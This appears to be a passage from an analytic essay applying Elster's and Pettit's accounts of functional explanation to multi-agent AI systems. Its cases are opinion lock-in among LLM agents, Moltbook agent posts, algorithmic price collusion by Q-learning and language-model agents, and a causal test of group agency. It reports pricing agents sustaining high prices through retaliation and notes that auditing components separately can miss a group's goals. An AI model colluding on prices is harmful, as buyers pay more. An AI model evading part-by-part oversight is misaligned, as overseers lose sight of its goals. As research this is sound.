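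*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar lock-in. Once all the agents had adopted a belief, they kept it when the researchers removed the pressure that had spread it. The experiments in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) seem to conflict with this, because making a tenth of the agents stubborn barely moved the average opinion and mostly kept the group from agreeing at all. But a tenth may be too few. The 20 stubborn agents in the worked case make up 29% of the enlarged group, although De Marzo and colleagues found some questions on which less than 10% was enough.

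### Why the stuck group has no goal

We know the whole mechanism here, and it contains a feedback loop. When most agents have picked B, the next agent sees a lopsided list and usually picks B, which keeps the list lopsided for everyone else. So the pattern has an effect that maintains it, much as Elster's fifth condition requires. But his second condition fails, because the lopsided list doesn't benefit anyone. The agents gain nothing by agreeing, and they lean toward A.

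B has no proper function either. Agents pick B more often than A only because B is already common, and they would have held on to A even more firmly if A had been equally common. B does help keep itself common, but that doesn't make doing so its function. A rut in a dirt road also keeps itself deep, because wheels slide into it and wear it down further, yet that isn't the rut's function.

The stuck group shows persistence, because it returns to 94% on B after a small disturbance. It also shows a little plasticity, because it gets there from any start above the tipping point. A marble in a bowl shows both properties too. But the group has no other means of staying on B. If we showed every agent a false list with an even split, then by the fitted rule 69% of them would pick A at their next turn, and nothing in the group would counteract the change. A group that was steering toward B would have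 to counteract it, for example by passing around the true count.

Renewable energy is a harder case because the groups' behavior looks more like steering. They returned to renewable energy from almost any starting point and after a great deal of pressure. But each agent's own leaning toward it is strong enough to explain the return without a further aim that belongs to the group.

De Marzo and colleagues count a group as misaligned when it gets stuck on an opinion that goes against its own tendency. That would include a pizza-leaning group stuck on pasta, which is one of their questions, but also a group stuck on a kind policy when its model leaned toward a cruel one. They warn that a tipped group "would systematically deviate from human values", but this follows only if the model's own leaning matches those values. They also measured that leaning by showing agents lists of other agents'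 opinions, and a model might lean differently without seeing them.

### Larger groups are more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) compares what groups of agents ended up doing with what the agents chose before any interaction. The agents met in random pairs, and each picked one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings.

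That leaves only 1,365 possible histories. The researchers made a table of how likely a model was to pick each word after each history, then ran the game from the table instead of querying the model every time. This let them simulate populations of ten thousand or more agents.

The tests covered four models and eleven pairs of words, at first with groups of 24 agents. Sometimes the group exaggerated its members' leaning. Agents that slightly preferred "Mexican" to "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than would be expected from their first choices. Sometimes the group developed a preference that its members lacked at the start, as when agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" mostly settled on "African". Sometimes the group reversed its members' leaning. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

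The outcome also became more certain as populations grew. In GPT-4o populations, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% with increasing size. For nearly every combination of model and words, the same word always won above a certain population size, which was two agents in one case and about ten thousand in another. In a few cases, large Llama populations never settled on either word.

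The table of probabilities already accounts for a group reaching the same result in every run, against its members' first preference, so we don't need to say that the group wants that result. An agent's first choice shows only what it does with no history. An agent might slightly prefer "straight" at first but give that word up more readily after a mismatch than it would give up "gay". Luck in the first few meetings often decides the outcome in a small group, but it averages out in a large one, where small differences in how agents respond to their histories decide the outcome every time.

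Unlike the agents in the conformity experiments, these agents earn points for agreeing, which helps explain why they reach a convention at all. It doesn't explain which word they settle on, since either would have earned the same points. A functional explanation of why a group has a convention would therefore not explain why it has that particular one.

### Shared training

Agents can also behave alike because of something they had in common before they met. If a hundred students hand in the same wrong answer, they may have copied from each other, or they may have used the same textbook.

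Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to an earlier version of the word game. They showed 14 models a description of the game and asked whether it resembled any social science theory. Most models identified a coordination game and the best strategy, which was to repeat a word that had just worked. Many also predicted that the players would converge on one word. So the agents may have been repeating what their training data contained about such games, in which case we would learn little from the experiment about how conventions arise.

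Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that the models took the game to have only two players. If agents stuck to the first word that worked, as the models recommended, different pairs would stick to different words and the population would never agree. In the original experiment, small committed minorities overturned established conventions, and some Llama populations switched conventions without a committed minority.

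This is a good reply to the objection that the agents were reproducing an outcome they had memorized, but a weaker form of the objection remains. Training shaped how an agent responds to each history, and every agent in these populations had the same training, so the convention is a joint product of that training and the agents' interactions.

We need to hold the training fixed and change the interaction to see what the interaction contributes. De Marzo and colleagues did this by varying only how a group began. On the gender question, different starts led to opposite results, which shared training can't explain. On renewable energy, the start made no difference, so the shared leaning is enough to explain the result.

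A group's opinion can also shift because its members misread each other in the same way. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that readily believed each other and began with an average opinion of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. They should have agreed on something near 0.50, and GPT-5.4 agents did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents agreed on 0.15 and Llama 4 Scout agents on 0.01, because these two models tended to misread the others' opinions in one direction and the errors added up over the rounds. Without measuring how each model misreads, we would see a group move steadily to an extreme and might well look for an agent that was leading it.

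In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, discussion among agents reliably led to confident agreement on false claims for four of the eight models, regardless of which agents could talk to which. The result depended on the model and the wording of the prompt. Mixing models would not necessarily make the agents independent either. De Marzo and colleagues found that models from different companies mostly lean the same way on the same questions, which they attribute to overlapping training data and similar alignment methods.

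### Shared instructions on Moltbook

These causes are much harder to tell apart outside the laboratory. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, debated their own consciousness and declared humanity obsolete. Many people took this as a sign that the agents were collectively developing views of their own.

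The agents had much in common, including their instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that each agent regularly downloads the same checklist from Moltbook's server and carries it out step by step. The researchers collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found six changes to the site's instruction files in that time, using archived copies.

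When the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their activity fell by 88%. When a new checklist told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", the number of posts per day roughly halved. Someone who didn't know about the checklist might have thought the agents were losing interest in each other. The only community that appeared in the instructions' code examples, "general", received 63% of all posts, and almost two thirds of the posts there were automated cryptocurrency posts. Without those details, the concentration of posts in "general" might look like a wish for company.

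Before-and-after comparisons like these have no control group, and the site sometimes changed several things at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues also say that whatever stayed the same through all six changes, such as the agents' flattering tone, came from the underlying models. This is less convincing, because the changes mostly concerned how often and where agents posted, and we don't know whether the agents would have stayed flattering if the site had told them to be rude.

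### Hidden human direction

People could also be behind the posts. Owners write files that set out their agents' beliefs and personality, and a security flaw let people post directly through agents' accounts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human from machine activity by timing. The site instructed agents to check in every four hours or more, so an agent acting alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and human prompting should make those intervals less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap, then classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

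Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Li also traced six themes that had drawn wide attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. Crustafarianism, the talk of consciousness and the cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. The habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's instructions, which suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today".

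The timing test has a serious weakness. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the site changed the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5, in the middle of Li's two weeks of data. An agent that posted at every check, for five days at the old rate and five days at the new one, would have 30 gaps of four hours and 240 of half an hour, which gives a score of about 1.2. The test would classify this agent as human-influenced even though it only followed the site's schedule.

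Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study. Of these, 99 acted at irregular intervals, yet they typically acted every few minutes or faster, a pace no person could keep up. Li used posts but not comments, so the two results are not exactly comparable. Even so, irregular timing is clearly poor evidence that a person is directing an agent.

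Li's main check on the test was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again, but the results conflict. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, and concludes that human-influenced agents came back first. But Li also attributes a high share of autonomous accounts in the days after the restart to these agents resuming before their owners did, without needing to be set up again.

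Li also found that posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, and concluded that they had depended on people. But "my human" posts also fell almost fourfold, and Li attributes those to the instructions. A drop after the shutdown is therefore consistent with either cause, or with a novelty wearing off.

The evidence about four very active accounts is stronger. They wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of Li's data, almost all on a single day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart. This suggests that a person or group ran them with a common script. A few accounts that post enough can also look like a majority to agents that conform to what they see.

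If a person wrote the founding post of Crustafarianism, that person acted on purpose, but may not have had the aim that observers read into the religion. They may have wanted attention or a good joke. Knowing that a person started an idea also doesn't explain how it spread. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, describes Moltbook's agents as having "delegated agency". People write the instructions, but the agents then respond to each other around the clock, which can lead to results that no single person controls.

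Some evidence suggests that agents influenced each other. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that after one of their posts received many upvotes, they posted more and their writing drifted from their stated personas. This could be a feedback loop in which upvotes reinforce whatever earned them. But owners can also see upvotes, and may have told successful agents to post more. Even if the agents were responding on their own, the loop would explain the habits of individual agents but would not give Moltbook as a whole an aim.

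Researchers could partly settle this by running a closed copy of Moltbook, with the same models and instruction files but no way for people to post. If no religion appeared in many runs, the original probably owed a good deal to human posters. If one did appear, people posting secretly could not be the cause, but the personalities that owners wrote for their agents, or the science fiction in the models' training data, still might be. Researchers could then try rewriting the personality files and stopping the agents from reading each other's posts, to see which change made the religion disappear.

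## Why a pattern would come back if disturbed, with pricing algorithms as the test

If someone moves a few agents in a stuck opinion group to the other side, the group drifts back. The group's history explains which side it is on, while the rule its agents follow explains why it would return. Philip Pettit's *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000) uses this distinction, which he first published in 1996, to answer Elster. Elster wanted to know how a practice's effect helps to produce or sustain the practice. Pettit answers that an effect may explain why a practice would survive a threat, even if it has no part in why the practice arose or continues. He calls this ability to survive resilience.

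### The ball, the golf club and the unfilled jobs

Pettit imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. If a gust pushed the ball off course, the posts would push it back. No gust comes, and the ball never touches a post. The posts are a standby mechanism that explains why the ball's straight course isn't fragile, even though they didn't start the ball rolling and don't keep it rolling.

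Pettit's social example is the golf club. Suppose golf clubs spread only because people enjoy golf, and nothing ever selected them over other kinds of club. Their members also happen to make useful business contacts. If fees rose sharply, members would have to think about whether to stay, and would notice how much the contacts are worth to them. Those who left would lose out, and others would see it. So the clubs would survive because of an effect that had nothing to do with their spread. Pettit calls this virtual selection, meaning selection that would happen under pressure even if it has never happened before.

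The reply doesn't work in every case. Sociologists once explained social stratification, the unequal distribution of rights and privileges, by saying that it gets people to fill jobs that are vital but unattractive. Suppose stratification began to disappear and those jobs went unfilled. Everyone might notice the loss, but nobody could repair it alone, whereas a golfer can just renew a membership. Pettit therefore accepts this explanation only if an agency, such as a government, would step in and restore the old inequalities, and he doesn't say whether a government would.

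Another of his examples needs no such agency. A new government, persuaded by criminologists, makes sentences more lenient. Sooner or later somebody commits an outrageous crime, the media publicize it, and the public is furious. Politicians who want to be re-elected have to show they share the anger, and in a few seconds of television they can only do so by promising harsher sentences. The lenient policy doesn't last, even if it reduced crime. Harsh sentences are resilient because they placate the public, although nobody needs to have planned for them to last.

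### What Pettit concedes

Pettit agrees with Elster that most functional explanations in social science lack evidence of past selection, with exceptions such as firms in a competitive market. For the sake of argument, he also assumes that the effect of a practice explains neither why it began nor why it has continued. But he thinks a practice's resilience gives us reason to suspect that its effect has already helped to preserve it. For example, a golf club may have survived a recession thanks to its members' contacts.

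Elster and Pettit can both be right about the rulers who never had to force the poor to submit. The rulers' readiness to use force explains why the submission would have lasted even if the poor had changed their minds, but not why the poor submitted.

Elster could also say that the golf club is an ordinary case of people acting for reasons. Once fees rise, the members see the benefit and stay because of it, so the effect is no longer hidden from them. Pettit admits that many of his functional explanations may be of this kind.

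A more serious difficulty is showing that the standby mechanism exists. We can see the posts beside the ball, but we can't see what golfers would do if their fees doubled. Perhaps they would cancel and meet over dinner instead. Pettit makes it plausible that they would stay, but gives no record of what members did when fees rose. If nothing has ever disturbed a practice, its long life is no evidence that it is resilient. The missing-mechanism objection then applies to the standby mechanism, just as it applied to Elster's feedback loop.

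The claim that a pattern would come back if disturbed also has to specify the disturbance. The business contacts that members make might keep a golf club going if fees rose, but not if a law closed golf courses to save water. The best evidence comes from causing the specified disturbance and seeing whether the pattern returns. We can do this with software, though rarely with a society.

### Two programs that learned to charge high prices

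Economists worry that pricing programs might keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a small market to test this. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If they competed only once, each would charge about 1.47, the competitive price, at which neither could gain by changing its own price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

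Each firm left its price to a separate program that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one row for each pair of prices that the two firms could have charged in the last round, and one column for each price it could charge now. With 15 permitted prices, there are 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program updates the cell it used:

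new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest value in the next row)

The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, usually 0.95, sets how much the next round counts relative to this one. The programs choose prices at random at first, then less and less often, until each program always picks the price with the highest value in the current row. They start with no information about demand, and they affect each other only through their prices.

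Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning settings, and normally stopped a session when neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings, sessions took 850,000 rounds on average. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, the firms' profits ended up between 70% and 90%. In the main setting, with two firms, profits reached 85%, compared with 64% for three firms and 56% for four.

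High profits alone don't show what keeps prices up. At these prices, each firm could win customers by charging a little less. Either the programs had not learned this, or cutting the price was unprofitable because of how the other program would respond.

To find out which, the researchers took two programs that had finished learning and forced one of them, for a single round, to charge whatever price would earn it the most in that round. They then let both programs continue as usual. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and then both prices climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. For example, when both programs had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. Economists call such a reaction a punishment. It made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the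 program that made the cut typically lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profits.

After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. A marble lifted a little way up the side of a bowl and released rolls back down without first climbing higher. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment would make prices fall further before recovering, and that a system merely returning to rest would not behave this way.

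Once the programs have settled, neither cuts its price, so there is nothing to punish. An inspector who saw only the sales records would usually find two steady prices, or prices that alternate in a short cycle, and no sign of a threat. The punishment is a standby mechanism, like Pettit's posts, and the researchers could see it only by making one program cut its price.

But the programs did carry out the punishment while they were learning. They often cut prices at random then, and the reactions to those cuts are part of the reason that a cut now has a low value in their tables. So the punishment probably helped to produce the high prices as well as to protect them, though Pettit's argument requires only that it protect them. Punishment isn't always rare after learning, either. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues adapted the experiment to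 a market where firms can't observe everything, and found that a run of weak demand could set off a price war even though neither firm had cheated.

If the threat keeps prices high, then removing it should bring them down. Calvano and colleagues removed it in two ways. Programs that could not remember the last round had no way to punish anyone, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Programs with δ at 0.35, for which later losses counted for little, reached only 16%, and they would have reached about 12% merely by settling on the permitted price just above the competitive one. But in an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs chose how much to produce, those with no memory and no weight on the future held back production even more than those with both. Their high prices can't have depended on a threat, so the programs had probably just failed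 to learn.

### High prices by mistake

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) that much the same may be true of Q-learning. They reduced the market to two permitted prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price. Each program then has only 16 possible strategies, so they could check every pair.

About 43% of the 1,000 simulations ended with both programs using a strategy that punished price cuts and that neither could improve on. In another 4%, both always charged the low price. The remaining 53% ended in other pairs of strategies, in which at least one program could have done better. Across all simulations, both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time. Even if the punishing pairs charged it in every round, at least two fifths of the high pricing came from other pairs.

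The programs got stuck because they stopped exploring. To learn that high prices are profitable when both firms charge them, both programs have to try the high price in the same round, and more than once in fairly quick succession. At first this happens only when both choose it at random. The chance of that fell from 2% per round at about round 12,000 to less than 0.01% at about round 40,000. Programs that hadn't learned to charge high prices by then mostly kept the strategy they had. Den Boer and colleagues report that Abada and Lambin had also suggested that too little exploration could cause what looks like collusion.

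They also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced price cut test although its high prices don't rest on a threat against both firms:

| Last round | Firm 1 now charges | Firm 2 now charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | high | high |
| Only firm 1 low | low | low |
| Only firm 2 low | high | high |
| Both low | high | high |

Suppose we force firm 1 to cut its price. Both firms charge the low price in the next round, then both return to the high one, and firm 1 earns less overall than if it had kept its price high, unless it gives very little weight to the future. Firm 2's response looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, but firm 1 does not respond when firm 2 cuts its price. Firm 2 could therefore undercut forever and earn 0.368 per round instead of 0.338, and prices stay high only because its program never learned this.

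The obvious remedy is to force each firm to cut its price in turn. In the pair above, half of these cuts would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of forced cuts were profitable, so such lopsided pairs must have been rare among their fifteen-price sessions, unless they happened to override the program whose cut would be unprofitable nearly every time.

We can also calculate the best reply to each program's final strategy and see how much profit the other program misses by not using it. In the main setting, both programs were replying perfectly in about half of the sessions, and on average they missed only 0.2% of their profits. Den Boer and colleagues object that a small loss shows only that a program is near its best reply, not that the other program's strategy contains a threat. They are right, but the forced price cuts provide evidence of the threat, and the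 two findings together are much stronger than either alone.

Another test is to let the programs explore for longer, which should make high prices less common if they are mistakes. Calvano and colleagues found that profits tended to be highest when exploration was extensive, although too much eventually lowered them. In the two-price simulations, when random choices died out fastest, only 1% of pairs ended in a punishing strategy that neither could improve on, compared with 55% when they died out slowest. More exploration therefore produced more genuine threats, but 45% of pairs still ended without one.

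Better information may have the opposite effect. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which programs that also took account of what their other prices would have earned ended up at competitive prices. The threat may therefore depend on a rather primitive way of learning. Den Boer and colleagues would also like to see tests with permanent price changes, although Calvano and colleagues tried cuts that lasted five rounds, with similar results.

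I would expect a threat to explain most of the high prices in the fifteen-price market and a smaller share in the two-price one.

### Pricing agents built on language models

Den Boer and colleagues calculate that with a discount factor δ of 0.95, everything a firm earns after the first 165 rounds adds less than 0.1% to the total value of its profits. A firm that discounted the future this way would hardly gain from prices that rise only after hundreds of thousands of rounds. Agents built on language models don't have this problem, because they come already trained.

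In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put such agents into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received prices and its own results from up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written earlier. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. With GPT-4, prices rose well above the competitive level. One version of the instructions added that a lower price usually sells more, and agents with that version charged 1.69 on average. A second version, which only repeated the importance of profit, led to even higher prices and profits near the monopoly level. In February 2026 the researchers tested the second version again with GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

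The agents' notes suggest a reason, since some of them warned against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues restarted old runs at an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Over 3,024 restarts, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, which might have affected prices, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

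These effects are less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. So the notes account for part of the high prices, perhaps a small part.

A price war might not actually follow a price cut. In the runs with the highest prices, when one agent's price fell, the other's tended to fall by about a tenth as much in the next round. This reaction then roughly halved each round, so the reactions add up to about a fifth of the original cut. Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single round. Under the experiment's demand formula, that firm earns about 9% more in that round and later loses about 3% of a round's profit to the other firm's reaction, so the cut is profitable. If the agents always reacted this mildly, there would be no effective threat to deter price cuts.

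The agents may react more strongly to a large, sudden cut than to the small changes that make up most of the record. Or they may be avoiding a price war that would never come, in which case the high prices would last only until some agent tried a cut and found it profitable. We could find out which by forcing one agent to cut its price sharply, as Calvano and colleagues did. This would be easy, since Fish and colleagues can already restart any run from any round.

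Much also depends on how firms set up their agents. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs ended up pricing near cost. Of the 21 pairings without a rule called UCB, 20 did so within ten million rounds. UCB favours prices it has tried less often, and two UCB programs facing each other stayed near the highest permitted price. Since UCB learns only from its own profits and never uses the rival's price, this looks more like a failure to learn than a threat.

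Language-model agents that read the full record of past prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high when they competed against copies of themselves. Agents that read only a summary, and set the probability of charging each price every 25 rounds, drove prices down toward cost. The two setups differ in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters. An agent may need to see a price cut quickly to respond to it. One could test this by giving the first kind of agent its price record 25 rounds late and changing nothing else.

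When Bichler and colleagues mixed different arrangements, some markets never settled on a price. One agent would set a high price, and the other would charge less and take the customers. The first would then either cut its price briefly to win some of them back or return to the ceiling. Both prices could stay above cost throughout. To test whether such a market recovers from a disturbance, we could check whether the average price over a few hundred rounds returns to its old value, since there is no settled price to return to.

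### Petrol stations and human sellers

All of these markets are simulations, and their competitive price comes from a formula. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared pricing programs with people in the same market. With two firms, prices stayed level or rose as programs replaced people. With three firms, programs weakened competition only when most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. Human sellers can keep prices high too, so anyone who blames software for a high price has to compare that price with what people would have charged, which may be well above the formula's price.

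Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu on competition and algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations as empirical support for concerns about such software. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and others, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But firms whose markups were about to grow anyway may have been more likely to adopt the software, so this doesn't yet show that the software caused the faster growth.

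Even if it was, we wouldn't know whether a threat keeps those prices up. Nobody can rerun a year of petrol sales with one price changed, but an accident could serve the same purpose. If a software fault made one station sell too cheaply for an afternoon, researchers could check whether its neighbors cut their prices, whether the station lost money over the following weeks, and whether prices then returned to their old level. A neighbor matching the low price for the afternoon would prove little, since ordinary competitors do that too, but a loss over the following weeks would distinguish punishment from ordinary competition.

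### Do these programs serve high prices?

Two competing pricing programs are a small AI collective. If "they serve high prices" means that their interaction raises prices, the simulations support the claim for Q-learning and for some arrangements of language-model agents. The role reading also holds for Q-learning. When the programs had no memory and so could not respond to price cuts, profits fell almost to the competitive level, which shows that their habit of responding contributes to high prices.

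On the proper-function reading, keeping prices high can be a function of each program's own strategy. Q-learning keeps a choice because of the profit that followed it, and charging a high price after a round of high prices was profitable partly because the other firm then kept its price high too. So the program still makes that choice partly because it helps keep prices high, at least where a threat has made price cuts unprofitable. The pair of programs doesn't have this function, because nobody kept or copied whole pairs for charging high prices together.

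The forced cuts are direct evidence of goal-directed behavior. Prices came back after a disturbance, which shows persistence. In 92% of the sessions that Calvano and colleagues examined, they also came back from all 225 possible pairs of prices, which shows plasticity with respect to starting points. The stuck opinion groups passed similar tests, but their members lost nothing by leaving the majority, whereas the pricing programs react to a price cut in a way that makes it costly. The programs have no other means of keeping prices high, though. If a regulator hid each firm's price from the other, a Q-learning table would give them no way around it.

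Language-model agents are more flexible. Bichler and colleagues found that when the agents faced simple programs that always undercut, they pushed prices up by setting a high price for the other program to follow. Against slower learners, some agents earned more by charging less and taking the customers. Each agent did what earned its own firm the most, and high prices were one way to do that. If these agents had aimed to keep prices high, they would have done so even against the slower learners, where undercutting earned more.

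The researchers did not set high prices as a goal, in the instructions or otherwise. A Q-learning table contains estimates of one firm's profit and does not represent high prices as an end. A language-model agent that writes "avoid a price war" in its plan, and then charges more because of it, comes close to having high prices as a goal, but only as a means to profit. Elster would call an explanation based on that plan intentional, and for such agents he would be right. For Q-learning, the evidence supports the claim that two programs return to high prices when disturbed, each because doing so increases its own firm's profit.

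## Testing whether a group behaves as one agent

A single owner of both firms in the pricing experiment would also keep prices high. So we might describe the two programs as one seller that wants their joint profit, without asking how their habits arose. On a behavioral view of goals, this description is correct if it predicts what the pair does. It predicts their prices only fairly well, since a single owner would charge somewhat more than the programs did. A harder test would be to make production much more expensive for one firm. A single owner would raise that firm's price steeply and send its customers to the other firm, even if the first then earned almost nothing. A program that learns only from its own firm's profit isn't rewarded for giving up that profit to the other firm.

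### From lecterns to groups

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version of this view in *True Believers* (1981). He described the *intentional stance*, a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will act to get what it wants, given those beliefs. This works very well on people, fairly well on chess computers and a little on thermostats. Dennett held that anything we can reliably and extensively predict in this way really has beliefs and desires. Whether the predictions succeed is an objective matter, even though we choose whether to take the stance.

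The intentional stance has to give us predictions that we didn't already have, because otherwise it seems to fit everything. For example, we can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to be at the center of the civilized world and believes it is already there. Dennett replied that we already knew the lectern would stay put, and made up the desire to match.

Tollefsen (2002) argues in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* that certain groups are literally agents, and that social scientists should accept explanations that cite a group's own beliefs and aims. Moen replies in *Redundant Group Agency* that such explanations fail when members vote strategically. For example, a council might vote separately on whether a bridge is safe and whether the town can afford it, and build only if both votes pass. A councillor who thinks the bridge is safe but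 too expensive may vote "unsafe" to stop it. If enough councillors do this, the council officially believes something its evidence contradicts. Someone who expected the council to believe what its evidence supports would predict the wrong result, and would have done better to study the councillors.

Even when predictions about a group succeed, we might have been able to make them by studying the members alone. Dennett answered a similar worry about people by arguing that a physicist who predicted every movement on Wall Street would still miss that a stockbroker could have placed the same order with many different movements, and the market would have reacted the same way. Likewise, a prediction about a group adds something to what we know about its members if it stays correct when we replace them or change how they work.

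### A model that must stay correct under interventions

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) formalizes this idea. It starts with a *causal game*, a diagram of who decides what and what follows from those decisions. The diagram contains ordinary variables, such as an action and a reward, and a mechanism for each variable, which is the rule that sets its value. The mechanism for an action is the agent's policy, which can depend on other mechanisms. For example, couriers will drive differently if they learn that their bonus now depends on undamaged parcels instead of speed.

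A policy counts as an agent with utility *U* if it is always a best response to everything else:

policy ∈ arg max E[*U*], given all the other mechanisms

This means that no other policy would give a higher expected utility, and it must hold for every setting of the other mechanisms, including those that never occur in practice.

To find out whether a group is one agent, we take a detailed model of the group and build a simpler one with a single decision-maker in the group's place. We also need a way to translate outcomes and interventions from the detailed model into the simpler one. The simpler model is a valid *causal abstraction* if, for every intervention we can translate, it predicts the same outcome that we get by intervening in the detailed model and translating the result. If the decision-maker in a valid simpler model is an agent, we can treat the group as one agent.

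Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to *actor–critic* learning, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action, the action affects the state of the world, and the state affects the chance of a reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's only objective is a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's only objective is accuracy, so neither has the reward as its objective.

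Suppose action 1 leads to the good state 80% of the time and action 0 does so 30% of the time. The good state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.2. An accurate critic predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for action 1 and 0.41 for action 0, so the actor takes action 1. Swapping the two states' reward probabilities changes the critic's predictions to 0.34 and 0.69, and the actor switches to action 0. A model with one agent that maximizes reward predicts both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model predicts the actor's choice for every setting of the states and rewards.

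This solved a puzzle about incentives. The actor and critic together influence the state, as the one-agent model predicts, even though a standard method for reading incentives off such diagrams suggests that neither has any incentive to do so. Checking each part separately for a dangerous goal could therefore miss what the two do together.

The proof assumes that the critic is always accurate, and the simpler, one-agent model contains no critic. If someone tampered with the critic so that it predicted 0.9 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1, the actor would take action 0 whatever the rewards were, and the one-agent model would be wrong. So the pair behaves as a reward-maximizer only as long as we leave the critic alone, and we know this because we know how the pair works.

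A shared goal doesn't make two agents into one either. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive a payoff of 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can keep choosing 0. A single agent making both choices would pick 1 for both. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the two would count as one agent if each assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt. Whether a group behaves as one agent therefore depends partly on how its members reason about each other.

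### Ruling out agents that are too easy to find

Like Dennett's lectern, anything can be described as an agent in this framework. If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, every policy is a best response to it. Describing something as an agent with that utility function therefore makes no predictions that could turn out to be false.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A lectern does the same thing in every setting, so it doesn't qualify. But this condition isn't sufficient. Every policy is a best response under a constant utility, so something that changes its policy for no good reason would still qualify. We also need a utility under which some of the possible policies are not best responses.

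The definition allows Jørgensen and colleagues to prove a result, their Proposition 16, that rules out some collective agents. If each member's policy stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are, then the group is not a non-trivial agent. The proof makes two assumptions about the translation:

- Every intervention in the simpler model must correspond to some intervention on the real group. Otherwise we could invent responses to circumstances that nobody can bring about.
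- The simpler model must not merge different situations that the group's decision depends on. Suppose a delivery fleet always drives slowly in rain and fast in sunshine, and our model records both only as "weather". If rain became more common, the fleet would seem to have changed its policy, although no driver had.

If keeping customers away from staff began to cost the insurer money, its agents' rules about documents and callbacks would stay the same. If the chat agent's rule is also fixed, then by the proposition the three agents together are not a non-trivial agent. But if the group also includes a manager who reviews the rules every quarter and keeps the cheapest, the rules do respond to circumstances, and the proposition no longer applies. So the answer depends on whom we include in the group.

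Once pricing programs finish learning, their tables no longer change, so by Proposition 16 a pair of them is at most a trivial agent. Their prices still recover after a forced cut, because the tables already contain the reaction to it. A group can therefore recover from one kind of disturbance and still be unable to adjust when the reasons for its behavior disappear.

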